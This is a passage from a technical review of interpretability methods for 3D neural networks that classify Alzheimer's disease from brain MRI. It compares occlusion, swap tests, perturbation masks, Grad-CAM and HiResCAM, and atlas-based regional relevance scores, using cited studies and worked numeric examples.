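Rieke and colleagues used a cube 40 voxels wide. In their volume of 193 × 229 × 193 voxels, it fits in 154 × 190 × 154 positions, so moving it one voxel at a time requires about 4.5 million network runs for a single scan. At an assumed 100 runs per second, that would take more than 12 hours. A step of ten voxels reduces the number to 16 × 19 × 16, or about 4,900 runs, which would take less than a minute. The larger step produces a coarser grid, which software then enlarges to the size of the scan.

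The longer step loses little detail, because the cube is already large. *Hippocampal volume across age* (Nobis, Manohar and colleagues, 2019) reports an average volume of 3.9 ml for one hippocampus in 19,793 generally healthy adults with a mean age of 63. With 1 mm voxels, the cube's volume is 64 ml, more than 16 times as large. When it covers the hippocampus, it also covers the amygdala and much of the nearby temporal cortex, and the fall in probability could come from any of them. The cube also blurs the map. If the output depended on a single voxel, every cube containing that voxel would produce the same fall, and the heatmap would show a bright block 40 mm wide.

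A smaller cube gives a sharper map, but it may remove too little to affect the output. Yang, Rangarajan and Ranka (2018), in *Visual Explanations From Deep 3D Convolutional Neural Networks for Alzheimer's Disease Classification*, moved a cube 7 voxels wide through ADNI scans of 110 × 110 × 110 voxels, one voxel at a time, which took over a million runs per scan. The heatmaps were irregular and missed the regions that physicians consider important. They also point out that a cube may contain half cortex and half white matter, in which case nobody can tell which tissue caused the change in output.

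### Blanking whole regions

Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the cubes with segments that follow the anatomy. A program groups similar neighbouring voxels, first into large segments and then into smaller ones, at up to 20 levels of detail. It blanks each segment in turn, and the score of voxel *i* is the average change over the *N* levels:

*R*ᵢ = (1/*N*) · Σₙ |*p*(scan without *S*ₙ) − *p*(scan)|

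Here *S*ₙ is the segment that contains the voxel at level *n*. The procedure needs only a few hundred runs and tests both large and small areas. The lateral ventricles stood out clearly in the resulting heatmaps, but the cortex did not. The segmentation cuts the cortex into many pieces, and the method removes only one piece at a time.

Brain area occlusion, which Rieke and colleagues developed from this idea, blanks one atlas region, such as the left hippocampus, records the fall in probability, and restores the region before moving on to the next. An atlas with about 120 regions needs only about 120 runs. The method also gives a number for each region. Böhle and colleagues note that earlier Alzheimer's studies using occlusion had relied on visual impressions of the maps.

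Blanking whole atlas regions also has drawbacks, because every voxel in a region gets the same score and blanking a large region removes more tissue than blanking a small one. Rieke and colleagues found that nearly all the relevance in their network fell on the temporal lobe. They attribute this partly to blanking only one region at a time, which can hide the importance of the others.

### When another region carries the same evidence

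For example, suppose one network gives a 0.95 probability of Alzheimer's disease if it detects atrophy in at least one hippocampus, and 0.10 if it detects none. A second network gives 0.95 only if it detects atrophy in both. Suppose also that the patient has atrophy in both hippocampi, and that blanking one removes only the sign of atrophy there.

| Blanked | Probability if either side suffices | Probability if both sides are needed |
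|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Left hippocampus | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Right hippocampus | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For the first network, each hippocampus gets a score of 0, so the heatmap is blank even though the network uses only the hippocampi. For the second, each gets 0.85, and the two scores add up to 1.70, twice the fall from blanking both. A 40 mm cube would not reveal the problem, because the hippocampi are too far apart for one cube to cover both.

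Sensitivity analysis has the same problem with a saturated network, but occlusion works better when the excess evidence lies within one region. If mild atrophy of the left hippocampus is enough for a high score and the patient has severe atrophy there, the gradient may be zero, but blanking the whole region still lowers the score.

Rieke and colleagues recommend gradient-based methods when relevance is probably spread over the scan, because no single occlusion patch can cover it all. These methods help only if the network is not saturated.

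Researchers could also blank several regions together. Testing all 7,140 pairs of 120 regions is manageable, but there are about 10³⁶ possible combinations, too many to test. SHAP, which Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe in their 2022 review, approximates each region's average contribution over all combinations. In the example, it would give each hippocampus a score of 0.425 for both networks. These scores add up correctly, but they no longer show whether one damaged hippocampus is enough.

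### A blank that resembles atrophy

Blanking removes evidence, but it also puts a featureless cube into the scan, making it unlike any scan in the network's training data. The example ignored this second effect. The 2022 review points out that if the output changes, researchers cannot tell whether the blank's location or its unnatural content was responsible.

The fill value matters a lot. In the Input × Gradient example, the patient's fluid-filled voxel had a standardised value of −2. On the same scale, a healthy person's tissue might be +0.5, black is −2.25 and the average is 0.

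| Fill | Change in the patient's voxel | Change in the healthy person's voxel |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.25 | −2.75 |
| Average brightness | +2 | −0.5 |

A black cube hardly changes the patient's voxel but makes the healthy person's look like fluid. Filling the cube with average brightness moves the patient's voxel back towards normal. Rieke and colleagues set the cube to 0 but do not specify whether they did this before standardisation, when 0 means black, or after it, when 0 means average brightness. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes filling the patch with random values, but the resulting speckle does not resemble brain tissue either.

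Rieke and colleagues suspected that their own maps contained such an artefact. Their occlusion maps differed somewhat between patients and healthy people, whereas the maps from their other methods were quite similar for the two groups. They suggest that the network may have responded to the patch as if it were atrophy, which would raise the predicted probability of Alzheimer's disease when the patch covered certain areas.

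A blank patch that resembles atrophy would distort the maps of patients and healthy people in opposite directions. Suppose hiding a patient's damaged tissue lowers the probability of disease by 0.20, but the patch's resemblance to atrophy raises it by 0.15. The region then scores only 0.05. In a healthy person, the same resemblance lowers the probability of "healthy", so the region scores too high. Yang and colleagues' formula takes the absolute value of the change, so it would show even a rise caused entirely by the artefact as importance.

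### Swapping in real tissue

One remedy is to replace tissue with tissue from another brain instead of blanking it. Nigri, Ziviani and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep CNNs for MRI-Based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, argue that blanking part of a healthy brain could change the scan's correct label, because it reduces the amount of tissue, as the disease does. Their Swap Test copies a cube from the scan under study into the same place in a reference brain from the opposite class. For a scan classified as Alzheimer's disease, the reference is a healthy brain that the network classified correctly. The test records the probability of Alzheimer's disease after each copy and averages the results over several references (they used five).

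Occlusion measures whether the output holds without a region, while the Swap Test copies a region into a healthy brain to measure whether it can change the output. The Swap Test solves the interaction problem when one damaged hippocampus is enough to raise the output, because copying either one raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.95 and the test finds both. It fails when the network needs both hippocampi to be damaged, because copying only one changes nothing and the map is blank.

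Nigri and colleagues compared occlusion with the Swap Test, using cubes 20 voxels wide. They checked whether a scan and a slightly altered copy gave similar heatmaps. For their two 3D networks, the distances between the two maps were about 16 with the Swap Test, and 38 and 42 with occlusion. The average distance between maps of different scans was about 31, so the occlusion maps were very unstable. Averaging over five references may account for some of the Swap Test's advantage.

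They also compared each heatmap with a reversed version, made by replacing everything except the cube. Important regions should have opposite effects in the two versions, so the two heatmaps should correlate negatively. The correlations were −0.36 and −0.49 for the Swap Test, and 0.22 and 0.04 for occlusion. This comparison is less fair to occlusion, because its reversed version blanks more than 99% of the scan, and the network's output on such an image may mean very little.

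Although the copied tissue is real, the combined image does not show a real brain. Nigri and colleagues used only affine alignment, so folds of the cortex may not meet at the faces of the cube. Differences in brightness between the two scans could also leave a visible edge. The network may respond to these seams, and averaging over references removes these effects only if they vary from one reference to the next.

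### Simulating atrophy in a healthy brain

In *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021) simulated damage in one healthy person's grey matter map, where each voxel's value represents the amount of grey matter there. They moved a cube 20 voxels (30 mm) wide through the map and reduced the values inside it by 50%. At each position, they recorded the predicted probability of disease and the total relevance from LRP.

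Halving the grey matter has a clearer medical meaning than blanking a T1-weighted scan, because it should raise the predicted probability of disease. Starting from a healthy brain also avoids some redundancy, because no other region already shows atrophy. The person's hippocampal volume matched the expected value, and the network gave a 20% probability of disease before the test.

Simulated loss raised this probability in much the same regions that were bright in the averaged LRP maps. The LRP results also showed a ring, with total relevance highest when the cube just touched an important region and lower when it covered the region fully. Dyrba and colleagues suggest that the network was more sensitive to thinning of the grey matter than to an even loss of volume. They also note that the network responded to the sudden change in intensity at the cube's edge. Real atrophy has no such flat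 edges, so the ring may be mostly an artefact of the cube.

A 50% loss is also severe. In the study's training sample, the average hippocampal volume, counting both sides, was 6,235 mm³ in healthy people and 4,834 mm³ in Alzheimer's patients, or 22% lower. A region that matters at a 50% loss may have little influence at the levels of atrophy found in patients. Dyrba and colleagues call the result preliminary because the amount of computation required limited them to one participant. The test also shows which damage would make a healthy person look ill to the network, but it doesn't explain any particular patient's diagnosis.

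### Learning the smallest mask

The methods so far change one place at a time. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, instead search for the smallest set of pixels whose joint removal makes the score collapse. They give each pixel *u* a mask value *m*(*u*) between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the pixel alone and 0 replaces it completely. With a constant fill μ, the altered image is

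*x*′(*u*) = *m*(*u*) · *x*(*u*) + [1 − *m*(*u*)] · μ

They also tried noise and blurring as replacements. An optimiser then adjusts the mask to minimise

λ · Σᵤ [1 − *m*(*u*)] + *p*(*x*′)

The first term penalizes the amount removed, and the second is the class probability that remains. Suppose the penalty for removing one hippocampus is 0.10. If either damaged hippocampus is enough for the network to predict the class, the total is 0.95 with nothing removed, 1.05 with one removed and 0.30 with both removed. The mask with the lowest total therefore covers both, which solves the redundancy problem.

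If the network needs both hippocampi, removing one gives 0.20 and removing both gives 0.30. The best mask covers only one hippocampus, although the network uses both. Fong and Vedaldi also describe the opposite search, for the smallest part of the image that preserves the score, and it makes the opposite error.

| Method | Either side suffices | Both sides are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Blanking one region at a time | Highlights neither | Highlights both |
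| Swap Test | Highlights both | Highlights neither |
| Smallest mask that removes the score | Highlights both | Highlights one |
| Smallest part that preserves the score | Highlights one | Highlights both |

The optimiser may also fail to find the best mask. If it starts from an intact scan and either side alone is enough for the prediction, a small deletion on one side increases the penalty without lowering the probability. Fong and Vedaldi avoid this by starting with a circular mask in the centre of the image, just large enough to suppress the score almost entirely.

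More seriously, they found that an optimiser free to shape the mask tends to find unrealistic patterns that disrupt the network without hiding the object. In one photograph, it added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of deleting the pole that the network had recognised. To counter this, they shift the image slightly at random during the search, so that the mask cannot depend on exact pixel positions, and force the mask to be smooth. Blurring also causes fewer artefacts than noise or a constant fill, although a blurred hippocampus might still resemble a diseased one.

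In *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019) adapted the method to 3D grey matter maps from Alzheimer's patients, in which each voxel's value is the probability that it contains grey matter. They set the fill value to 1, so that the mask adds tissue instead of removing it, and optimised the mask to find the smallest addition that makes the network classify patients as healthy. Because they had aligned the scans non-linearly, they could also train one mask for a whole group of patients.

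The masks mostly covered small areas in and around the hippocampus, and masks trained on ADNI patients also worked on patients from an Australian study. A grey matter probability of 1 throughout a region is not realistic either, since a healthy brain has white matter and fluid among its grey matter. In a comparison of settings, every mask reduced the average predicted probability of Alzheimer's disease to less than one in a million. Such extreme outputs may mean the repaired scans differ from ordinary healthy ones.

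The method also needs clean data and careful tuning. The researchers had to remove one scan because the software had labelled the eyes as grey matter, and this error disrupted the training of the group mask. They chose the mask's size and smoothness settings partly by eye, so they could have favoured settings that produced plausible maps. The masks also changed when the researchers retrained the network.

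Adding tissue in this way works only on maps that measure tissue, because raising the values on a raw T1-weighted scan would just make the voxels look like white matter. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues propose replacing the masked area with the same area from a healthy version of the patient's brain. Most patients have no such scan, so another model would have to generate it, and any errors in that model would affect the heatmap.

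## Grad-CAM on volumes

Occlusion can take thousands of network runs per scan, and gradients at single voxels are noisy. Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) avoids both problems by working on the feature maps of a deep layer, which may have only a few hundred cells each. It needs one run of the network and part of a backward pass. However, the heatmap is coarse, and in some networks it can highlight a region that lowered the score.

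### From feature maps to a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced the method for photographs. They normally apply it to the last convolutional layer, because its filters respond to the most complex patterns and its maps still record where each pattern occurs. The fully connected layers that follow lose this information. On a brain scan, the steps are:

1. Run the network and store the chosen layer's feature maps, *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on.
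2. Backpropagate the raw class score *S* as far as that layer, which gives one gradient for every cell of every map.
3. Average the gradients of each map over all its cells. This average is the map's weight.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the results.
5. Replace negative values with zero.
6. Enlarge the result to the size of the scan by interpolation.

If each map has *Z* cells and *A*ₖ(*i*) is the value of map *k* at cell *i*, steps 3 to 5 are

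αₖ = (1/*Z*) · Σᵢ ∂*S*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*)

*L*(*i*) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · *A*ₖ(*i*))

The only change from Grad-CAM on photographs is that the average runs over depth as well as height and width. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (Draelos and Carin, 2021) gives this form for X-ray CT scans. The weight αₖ estimates how much the score would rise if the pattern behind map *k* became stronger, and the map shows where that pattern occurs in this scan.

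Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness by comparing several kinds of heatmap with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.25 for Grad-CAM and 0.17 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than earlier methods, but a correlation of 0.25 is weak, and occlusion is an imperfect reference.

### How much of the brain one cell covers

The width of one Grad-CAM cell in voxels equals the total stride, the product of all the reductions in map size up to the layer Grad-CAM uses. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chakroborty, Colafranceschi and Liu (2025) trained a 3D ResNet-18 (an 18-layer residual network) on ADNI scans. This network halves its maps five times, so its total stride is 2⁵ = 32.

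A common template with 1 mm voxels measures 182 × 218 × 182. A network of this kind reduces such a volume as follows:

| Maps taken after | Total stride | Cells | Width of a cell | Volume of a cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First residual stage | 4 | 46 × 55 × 46 | 4 mm | 0.06 ml |
| Second stage | 8 | 23 × 28 × 23 | 8 mm | 0.5 ml |
| Third stage | 16 | 12 × 14 × 12 | 16 mm | 4 ml |
| Fourth and last stage | 32 | 6 × 7 × 6 | 32 mm | 33 ml |

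At the last stage, 252 cells represent 7.2 million voxels, and each cell has more than eight times the average volume of a hippocampus. A single cell can contain the amygdala, the entorhinal cortex, the front of the hippocampus, nearby temporal cortex and the tip of the lateral ventricle. The hippocampus is about 4 cm long, so it usually extends into a second cell. A Grad-CAM map at this resolution cannot separate these structures, although the disease affects some of them earlier than others.

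Enlarging the map by interpolation hides how coarse it is. The 252 numbers become a smooth heatmap that seems to have a precise peak, but linear interpolation can only place that peak at the centre of a cell. Cells at the edge of the brain also cover empty background, so the colours spill past the brain's surface. Chakroborty and colleagues saw this with their ResNet-18. Heatmaps from their DenseNet, which passes each layer's feature maps on to several later layers, stayed mostly inside the brain, and they attribute the difference to the DenseNet's higher resolution.

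An earlier layer gives smaller cells, but its filters respond to simpler patterns. One early filter might respond to any boundary between grey matter and fluid, and such boundaries occur all over the brain. Grad-CAM gives the filter's whole map a single weight, so within that map a boundary in the cerebellum looks as important as an equally sharp one beside the hippocampus. A deep filter can combine many boundaries into a pattern that occurs in only one place. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located objects in photographs progressively less well when applied to earlier layers.

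Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* that neither early nor late layers suit brain scans well. Late layers work for photographs, they say, because objects are fairly large and consist of simpler parts. A white-matter lesion may be only a small group of unusually bright voxels, which a late layer's coarse cells can blur away, while the maps of early layers are noisy and fragmented. In their benchmarks, where the right region is known, Grad-CAM did not find it reliably at any of four depths. Thin structures are a problem even in photographs, and the cortex is only a few millimetres thick. Selvaraju and colleagues' maps, with 14 × 14 cells, missed some bicycles, probably because the frames were too thin.

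### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues recover fine detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided-backpropagation map, point by point. The product, Guided Grad-CAM, keeps the sharp lines of guided backpropagation only where Grad-CAM is bright. In a test with photographs that each contained two objects, people correctly identified which object the map was made for 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone.

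On a brain scan, nearly all the detail that Guided Grad-CAM shows within a 32 mm cell comes from guided backpropagation. If Grad-CAM highlights the cell around the left hippocampus and the Guided Grad-CAM map traces the lower edge of the hippocampus, Grad-CAM supports only the claim that something in that general area mattered. The edge comes from guided backpropagation, which can highlight voxels with no net effect on the score. Guided Grad-CAM also still produced convincing maps after researchers randomised a network's weights.

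### How averaging can highlight the wrong place

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight by averaging its gradients over the whole brain, but the same pattern may affect the network's output differently in different places. When it does, the heatmap can misrepresent what the network computed, as Draelos and Carin (2020) show in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*.

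Suppose a layer has one feature map with two cells, one over the temporal lobe and one over the cerebellum. The map's value is 1 in the temporal cell and 4 in the cerebellar cell. A linear layer multiplies the first value by 5 and the second by −1, so the temporal cell adds 5 to the score and the cerebellar cell subtracts 4, giving a score of 1.

The gradients are 5 for the temporal cell and −1 for the cerebellar cell, and their average is 2. Grad-CAM gives the temporal cell 2 × 1 = 2 and the cerebellar cell 2 × 4 = 8. The cerebellum appears four times as bright on the map, although it counted against the diagnosis. Dropping negative values does not help, because the averaging has already made the cerebellar value positive. If the gradients were 3 and −3, the average would be 0 and the map would be blank.

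Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

*L*(*i*) = Σₖ *A*ₖ(*i*) · ∂*S*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*)

In the example, this gives 5 and −4, the correct contributions. HiResCAM is Input × Gradient applied to a deep layer instead of the scan, so it also has an implicit baseline of zero. That baseline is easier to interpret in a feature map than in the scan, because a zero after a ReLU usually means that the pattern is absent.

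Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM gives each cell's exact contribution if only one linear layer follows the feature maps. They also asked online workers to compare HiResCAM and Grad-CAM maps on photographs, using a network of this type. For most kinds of object, the workers found the Grad-CAM maps larger, smoother and more focused on the object. The Grad-CAM maps were therefore more plausible, even though HiResCAM was provably more faithful in this network.

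On chest CT scans, Grad-CAM made it seem that a network had recognised two lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, whereas HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. The proof is the reason to believe HiResCAM here, and it would hold even if the highlighted organ were unexpected.

### Networks in which the flaw cannot arise

Many networks end in global average pooling, which replaces each of the last feature maps with the mean of its cells. One linear layer then computes the score from these means:

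*S* = *w*₁ · mean(*A*₁) + *w*₂ · mean(*A*₂) + … + *b*

Each cell contributes equally to its map's mean, so the gradient is *w*ₖ/*Z* everywhere in map *k*, and averaging it leaves it unchanged. Before Grad-CAM drops the negative values, it therefore gives the same map as HiResCAM, and the values add up to the score apart from the constant *b*.

For example, if the two-cell network used global average pooling and a weight of 4, the score would be 4 × 2.5 = 10, and both gradients would be 2.

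| | Temporal cell | Cerebellar cell |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map, both networks | 1 | 4 |
| Separate weights: true contribution | 5 | −4 |
| Separate weights: Grad-CAM | 2 | 8 |
| Global average pooling: true contribution | 2 | 8 |
| Global average pooling: Grad-CAM | 2 | 8 |

The two networks have identical Grad-CAM maps, but the map is correct only for the second network. Readers therefore need to know what a network's final layers are to interpret its Grad-CAM map.

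| Network | After the last convolutional layers | Grad-CAM exact for cells? | HiResCAM exact for cells? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rieke and colleagues; Chakroborty and colleagues' baseline | Several fully connected layers | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Chakroborty and colleagues' DenseNet; Draelos and Carin's CT network | One linear layer with separate weights for different places | Not guaranteed | Yes |
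| Chakroborty and colleagues' ResNet-18; Siegel and colleagues' ResNet-50 | Global average pooling and one linear layer | Yes, before dropping negatives | Yes |

The name of an architecture is not enough to tell whether a network ends in global average pooling. DenseNets usually do, but Chakroborty and colleagues' version does not. Yang and colleagues used a ResNet that originally ended in max pooling and fully connected layers. They replaced these with global average pooling so that they could use class activation mapping (CAM), the older method that Grad-CAM generalises. They then had to retrain the network, which they note could affect its accuracy.

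Small networks without global average pooling may produce finer maps. Chakroborty and colleagues' baseline, which has the same numbers of filters as Rieke and colleagues' network, pools by factors of 2, 3, 2 and 3. Its last convolutional layer comes before the final pooling step and so has a total stride of only 12. But because three fully connected layers follow, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to show which locations the network used.

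Averaging may do more harm on brain scans than on photographs, because the hippocampus is in nearly the same place in every aligned scan, whereas a dog can appear anywhere in a picture. A fully connected layer can therefore learn that a pattern indicates disease in the temporal lobe but not in the cerebellum. Grad-CAM loses this distinction when it averages the gradients over all positions.

Even with global average pooling, the result is exact only for the maps that enter the pooling. In a ResNet, these are the last block's output after its final ReLU. If the software takes the maps before that ReLU, the gradient is zero wherever the ReLU is inactive, and the averaging flaw can recur.

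The result is also exact only for cells, not for individual voxels. The filter sizes and strides in Chakroborty and colleagues' ResNet-18 allow each final cell to draw on a block 435 voxels wide, which is larger than the whole scan. Voxels near the cell's centre normally have the most influence, but a bright cell over the temporal lobe does not prove that the evidence came from there.

### Negative values and predictions of age

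Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values from the map because, in a photograph, they probably belong to other objects. Without this step, their error in locating objects rose from 60% to 75%. A brain scan contains no other objects, and negative values may be evidence of health, such as an intact hippocampus, which the standard map leaves out. Reversing the sign of the gradients reveals this evidence, and Selvaraju and colleagues propose using such maps to show what would change the network's decision.

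Yang and colleagues instead take the absolute value in their 3D version of CAM because areas that strongly lower the score also matter, although this hides whether an area raises or lowers the score.

If researchers use the probability instead of the raw score, the two classes' gradients are exact opposites. Grad-CAM then shows in one class's map what it drops from the other's, so the two maps never overlap before enlargement.

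Dropping negatives is harder to justify when a network predicts a quantity, such as age, because a negative value means only that a region lowered the prediction. Siegel and colleagues rescaled ages so that the training average was 0 and the standard deviation was 1. Suppose that one cell contributes +0.2 and another −1.2, with no constant term. The output is −1, so the network predicts an age one standard deviation below average. The standard map shows only the first cell, which raised the predicted age, and omits the second, which was mainly responsible for the prediction. If every region lowered the predicted age, the map would be blank.

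Positive values alone are appropriate for finding what made a brain look old. Siegel and colleagues kept only these when they compared 142 people with multiple sclerosis to matched controls, and absolute values gave similar patterns. To find all the regions the network used, researchers need the negative values too.

### Results on brain MRI

The code that Rieke and colleagues published includes a rough version of Grad-CAM, with a note that it seems to work on photographs but not on brain scans. They give no reason. The cause may be Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients, because their network has several fully connected layers, or it may be an error in the unfinished code.

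Later studies are more positive. Chattopadhyay, Joshy and colleagues (2024) applied Grad-CAM and occlusion to networks trained on T1-weighted scans in *Comparison of Explainable AI Models for MRI-based Alzheimer's Disease Classification*. They report that the highlighted features agreed with what other methods have shown about the disease, and that Grad-CAM and occlusion picked out features at different scales. The agreement is evidence that the heatmaps are plausible, but it doesn't show that they faithfully reflect how the networks reached their predictions.

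Ropjak and Cernekova show a Grad-CAM map for a patient whom their ten-layer ResNet classified correctly. They interpret it as a response to cortical atrophy and enlarged ventricles, with a little activation in the background. They had cropped the scans to the brain and resized them to 128 × 128 × 128 voxels. They do not specify the network's total stride, but if it was 32, the last feature maps had 4 × 4 × 4 cells, each covering a quarter of the brain's length, width and height. A bright cell near the middle of the brain would then include part of the ventricles regardless of what the network had responded to.

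Chakroborty and colleagues reported 95% accuracy for their pretrained ResNet-18 and 92% for their DenseNet. But they split their 1,300 scans at random without keeping each person's scans together, so some of the accuracy could come from recognising individual brains. A heatmap that stays inside the brain, or even centres on the temporal lobe, would not rule this out.

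## From heatmap to named brain region

A heatmap contains millions of scores, but papers usually summarise it in a phrase such as "the network focuses on the temporal lobe". To produce this summary, researchers divide the brain into named regions, combine the scores within each one and rank the results. The top-ranked region depends heavily on how they combine the scores.

### Sum, density and gain

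Researchers lay an atlas over each aligned heatmap, compute one score per region, average these scores over a group of people and rank the regions. Böhle and colleagues define three scores. For a region *r* with *N*ᵣ voxels and heatmap values *R*ᵢ, they are

sum(*r*) = Σ *R*ᵢ over all voxels *i* in *r*

density(*r*) = sum(*r*) / *N*ᵣ

gain(*r*) = average sum(*r*) in patients / average sum(*r*) in healthy controls

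In the following invented example, each score puts a different region first.

| Region | Voxels | Sum, patients | Sum, controls | Density, patients | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle temporal gyrus | 80,000 | 800 | 400 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Hippocampus | 8,000 | 240 | 60 | 0.03 | 4 |
| Amygdala | 2,000 | 40 | 4 | 0.02 | 10 |

All three regions belong to the temporal lobe, so a paper could report a temporal focus whichever score it used.

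The sum favours large regions. In 37 healthy adults from the scan database *CERMEP-IDB-MRXFDG*, the two hippocampi had an average combined volume of 4.5 ml. The middle and inferior temporal gyri, two folds on the outer and lower side of the temporal lobe, had 34 ml, including their white matter. A heatmap with the same score everywhere would therefore give these gyri more than seven times the sum of the hippocampi.

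Density removes this advantage, but a few stray bright voxels can raise the average of a small region considerably. Small regions therefore tend to fall at both the top and the bottom of a density ranking. Gain is unstable where controls have little relevance. If the controls' sum for the amygdala in the example fell from 4 to 2, its gain would double to 20, even though the patients' sum had not changed. When Böhle and colleagues varied the β setting of LRP, the ten leading regions changed more under gain than under sum or density, probably for this reason.

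The region names are approximate too. Rieke and colleagues used the Automated Anatomical Labeling (AAL) atlas, which is based on a single person's brain. According to *The Brain Atlas Concordance Problem*, the atlas's makers extended the cortical regions into the white matter to allow for differences between people. Böhle and colleagues used a different atlas and caution that it matches an individual patient's brain imperfectly, and probably less well where there is atrophy. A score for "hippocampus" may therefore include some of the fluid beside a shrunken hippocampus.

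The ranking leaves out relevance outside the labelled regions, so a regional table could miss a network's reliance on the outer border of the brain. Such a cue could come from skull stripping, the subject of *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*.

### How much of the temporal focus is region size?

Rieke and colleagues averaged heatmaps over the 30 patients and 30 controls in a test set, then calculated each AAL region's share of the whole brain's relevance. In patients, the middle temporal gyrus had the largest share with all four methods. It is also one of the largest regions in the atlas, so its share means little without a baseline.

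Rieke and colleagues do not report what share of a uniform heatmap would fall in the middle temporal gyrus, so the baseline used here is a new calculation from region sizes in *Regions of Interest as nodes of dynamic functional brain networks*. In that study, the 116 AAL regions averaged 1,366 voxels, or about 158,500 in total, and the largest had 4,370. A left-right pair of regions can therefore hold at most 2 × 4,370 / 158,500 = 5.5% of the labelled voxels. The middle temporal gyrus would receive at most this share of a uniform heatmap, and probably not much less.

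Brain area occlusion needs a different baseline because region size affects the sum twice. Blanking a larger region removes more tissue, and the sum multiplies the resulting fall in probability by the region's number of voxels. If the fall were proportional to region size, the sum would be proportional to size squared. With the mean above and the study's standard deviation of 930 voxels, the largest possible share would then be about 12%.

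| Method | Middle temporal gyrus, patients | Middle temporal gyrus, controls | Most that size alone would give (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 6.1% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Guided backpropagation | 7.0% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Occlusion | 12.1% | 6.2% | 5.5% |
| Brain area occlusion | 29.7% | 20.4% | 12% |

The calculation assumes that Rieke and colleagues combined the left and right sides, since their table does not separate them, and that their whole-brain total covers only labelled voxels. If the total also includes deep white matter and other unlabelled tissue, the baselines should be lower. For example, 5.5% would become 4.4% if the labelled regions made up 80% of the brain.

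Sensitivity analysis gives the middle temporal gyrus about the same share of relevance as a uniform map would. In patients, the three regions with the most relevance are the middle temporal, inferior temporal and fusiform gyri, which together hold only 16.6% of it. The fourth is Crus I, a large part of the cerebellum, which Alzheimer's disease affects late. Guided backpropagation gives the middle temporal gyrus slightly more than the uniform share in patients and less in controls, where Crus I ranks first.

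Occlusion assigns the gyrus more than twice the baseline relevance in patients, but only slightly more than the baseline in controls. This difference may arise partly because the blank cube resembles atrophy. Because the cube is 40 mm wide, some of the relevance may also belong to neighbouring regions.

Brain area occlusion provides the best evidence of the four methods. Even after counting size twice, this gyrus's share is about 2.5 times the baseline in patients and 1.7 times in controls. The network's output probably depended on the gyrus more than its size would suggest, unless the blanked-out area itself caused the effect.

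Rieke and colleagues say the focus is strongest in the medial part of the temporal lobe, where the disease begins. Their regional table gives little support for this, because the middle temporal gyrus is on the outer side of the lobe. Of the medial structures, the parahippocampal gyrus (5.4%, for occlusion in patients) and the hippocampus (4.1%, for brain area occlusion in patients) each appear once among the top four regions. A small structure can be bright and still have a low sum, so sums divided by region volume would be more informative. Rieke and colleagues suggest that the area around the hippocampus mattered more than the hippocampus itself because their patients had advanced disease, but region size may be a simpler explanation.

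The averaged heatmaps of patients and controls also look alike. With sensitivity analysis, the top four regions are the same in both groups, in the same order, and their shares differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. Rieke and colleagues find this reasonable, because a network should use the same regions to detect the disease or rule it out. But a heatmap that reflected only the general structure of the brain would also be similar in both groups.

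### Comparing patients with controls

Böhle and colleagues compared LRP with guided backpropagation on 172 test scans from 30 patients and 30 controls. As with the whole maps, only LRP gave patients consistently higher regional sums. With guided backpropagation, controls had the higher average in several regions, including the cerebral white matter and the cerebellum. Dividing the sums by region size made the contrast between the methods clearer, as the resulting densities of the two groups overlapped heavily with guided backpropagation but much less with LRP.

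The gain is also higher because LRP distributes a higher Alzheimer's score in patients than in controls. Suppose the average score is 0.9 in correctly classified patients and 0.15 in controls. If LRP divided the score among the regions in the same proportions in everyone, every region would have a gain of 6. A gain above 1 therefore does not show that a region matters to the diagnosis, and only differences in gain between regions provide information about location.

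The regions with the highest LRP gain included the transverse temporal gyrus, the hippocampus, the planum temporale and the amygdala. The disease affects the hippocampus and amygdala early. The other two lie on the upper surface of the temporal lobe and mainly process sound and speech. They count towards a "temporal" focus, but the disease does not usually begin there.

Böhle and colleagues also asked whether the heatmaps followed individual patients' anatomy. Among correctly classified patients, LRP relevance in the hippocampus correlated with hippocampal volume at −0.56, so patients with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance there. The correlation for guided backpropagation was 0.10 and not statistically significant.

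This is better evidence than a bright hippocampus in an average map, because the heatmap has to change from patient to patient in the right direction. But a correlation of −0.56 accounts for only about 31% of the variation, and Böhle and colleagues make no causal claim. Patients with a small hippocampus often have atrophy elsewhere too, which could raise the class score and therefore the relevance in many regions at once.

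The result for guided backpropagation is also hard to interpret, because if the network is saturated, a badly shrunken hippocampus may have a smaller gradient than a mildly shrunken one. Even a faithful map of the gradient would then show no negative correlation.

### Counting voxels with high gradients

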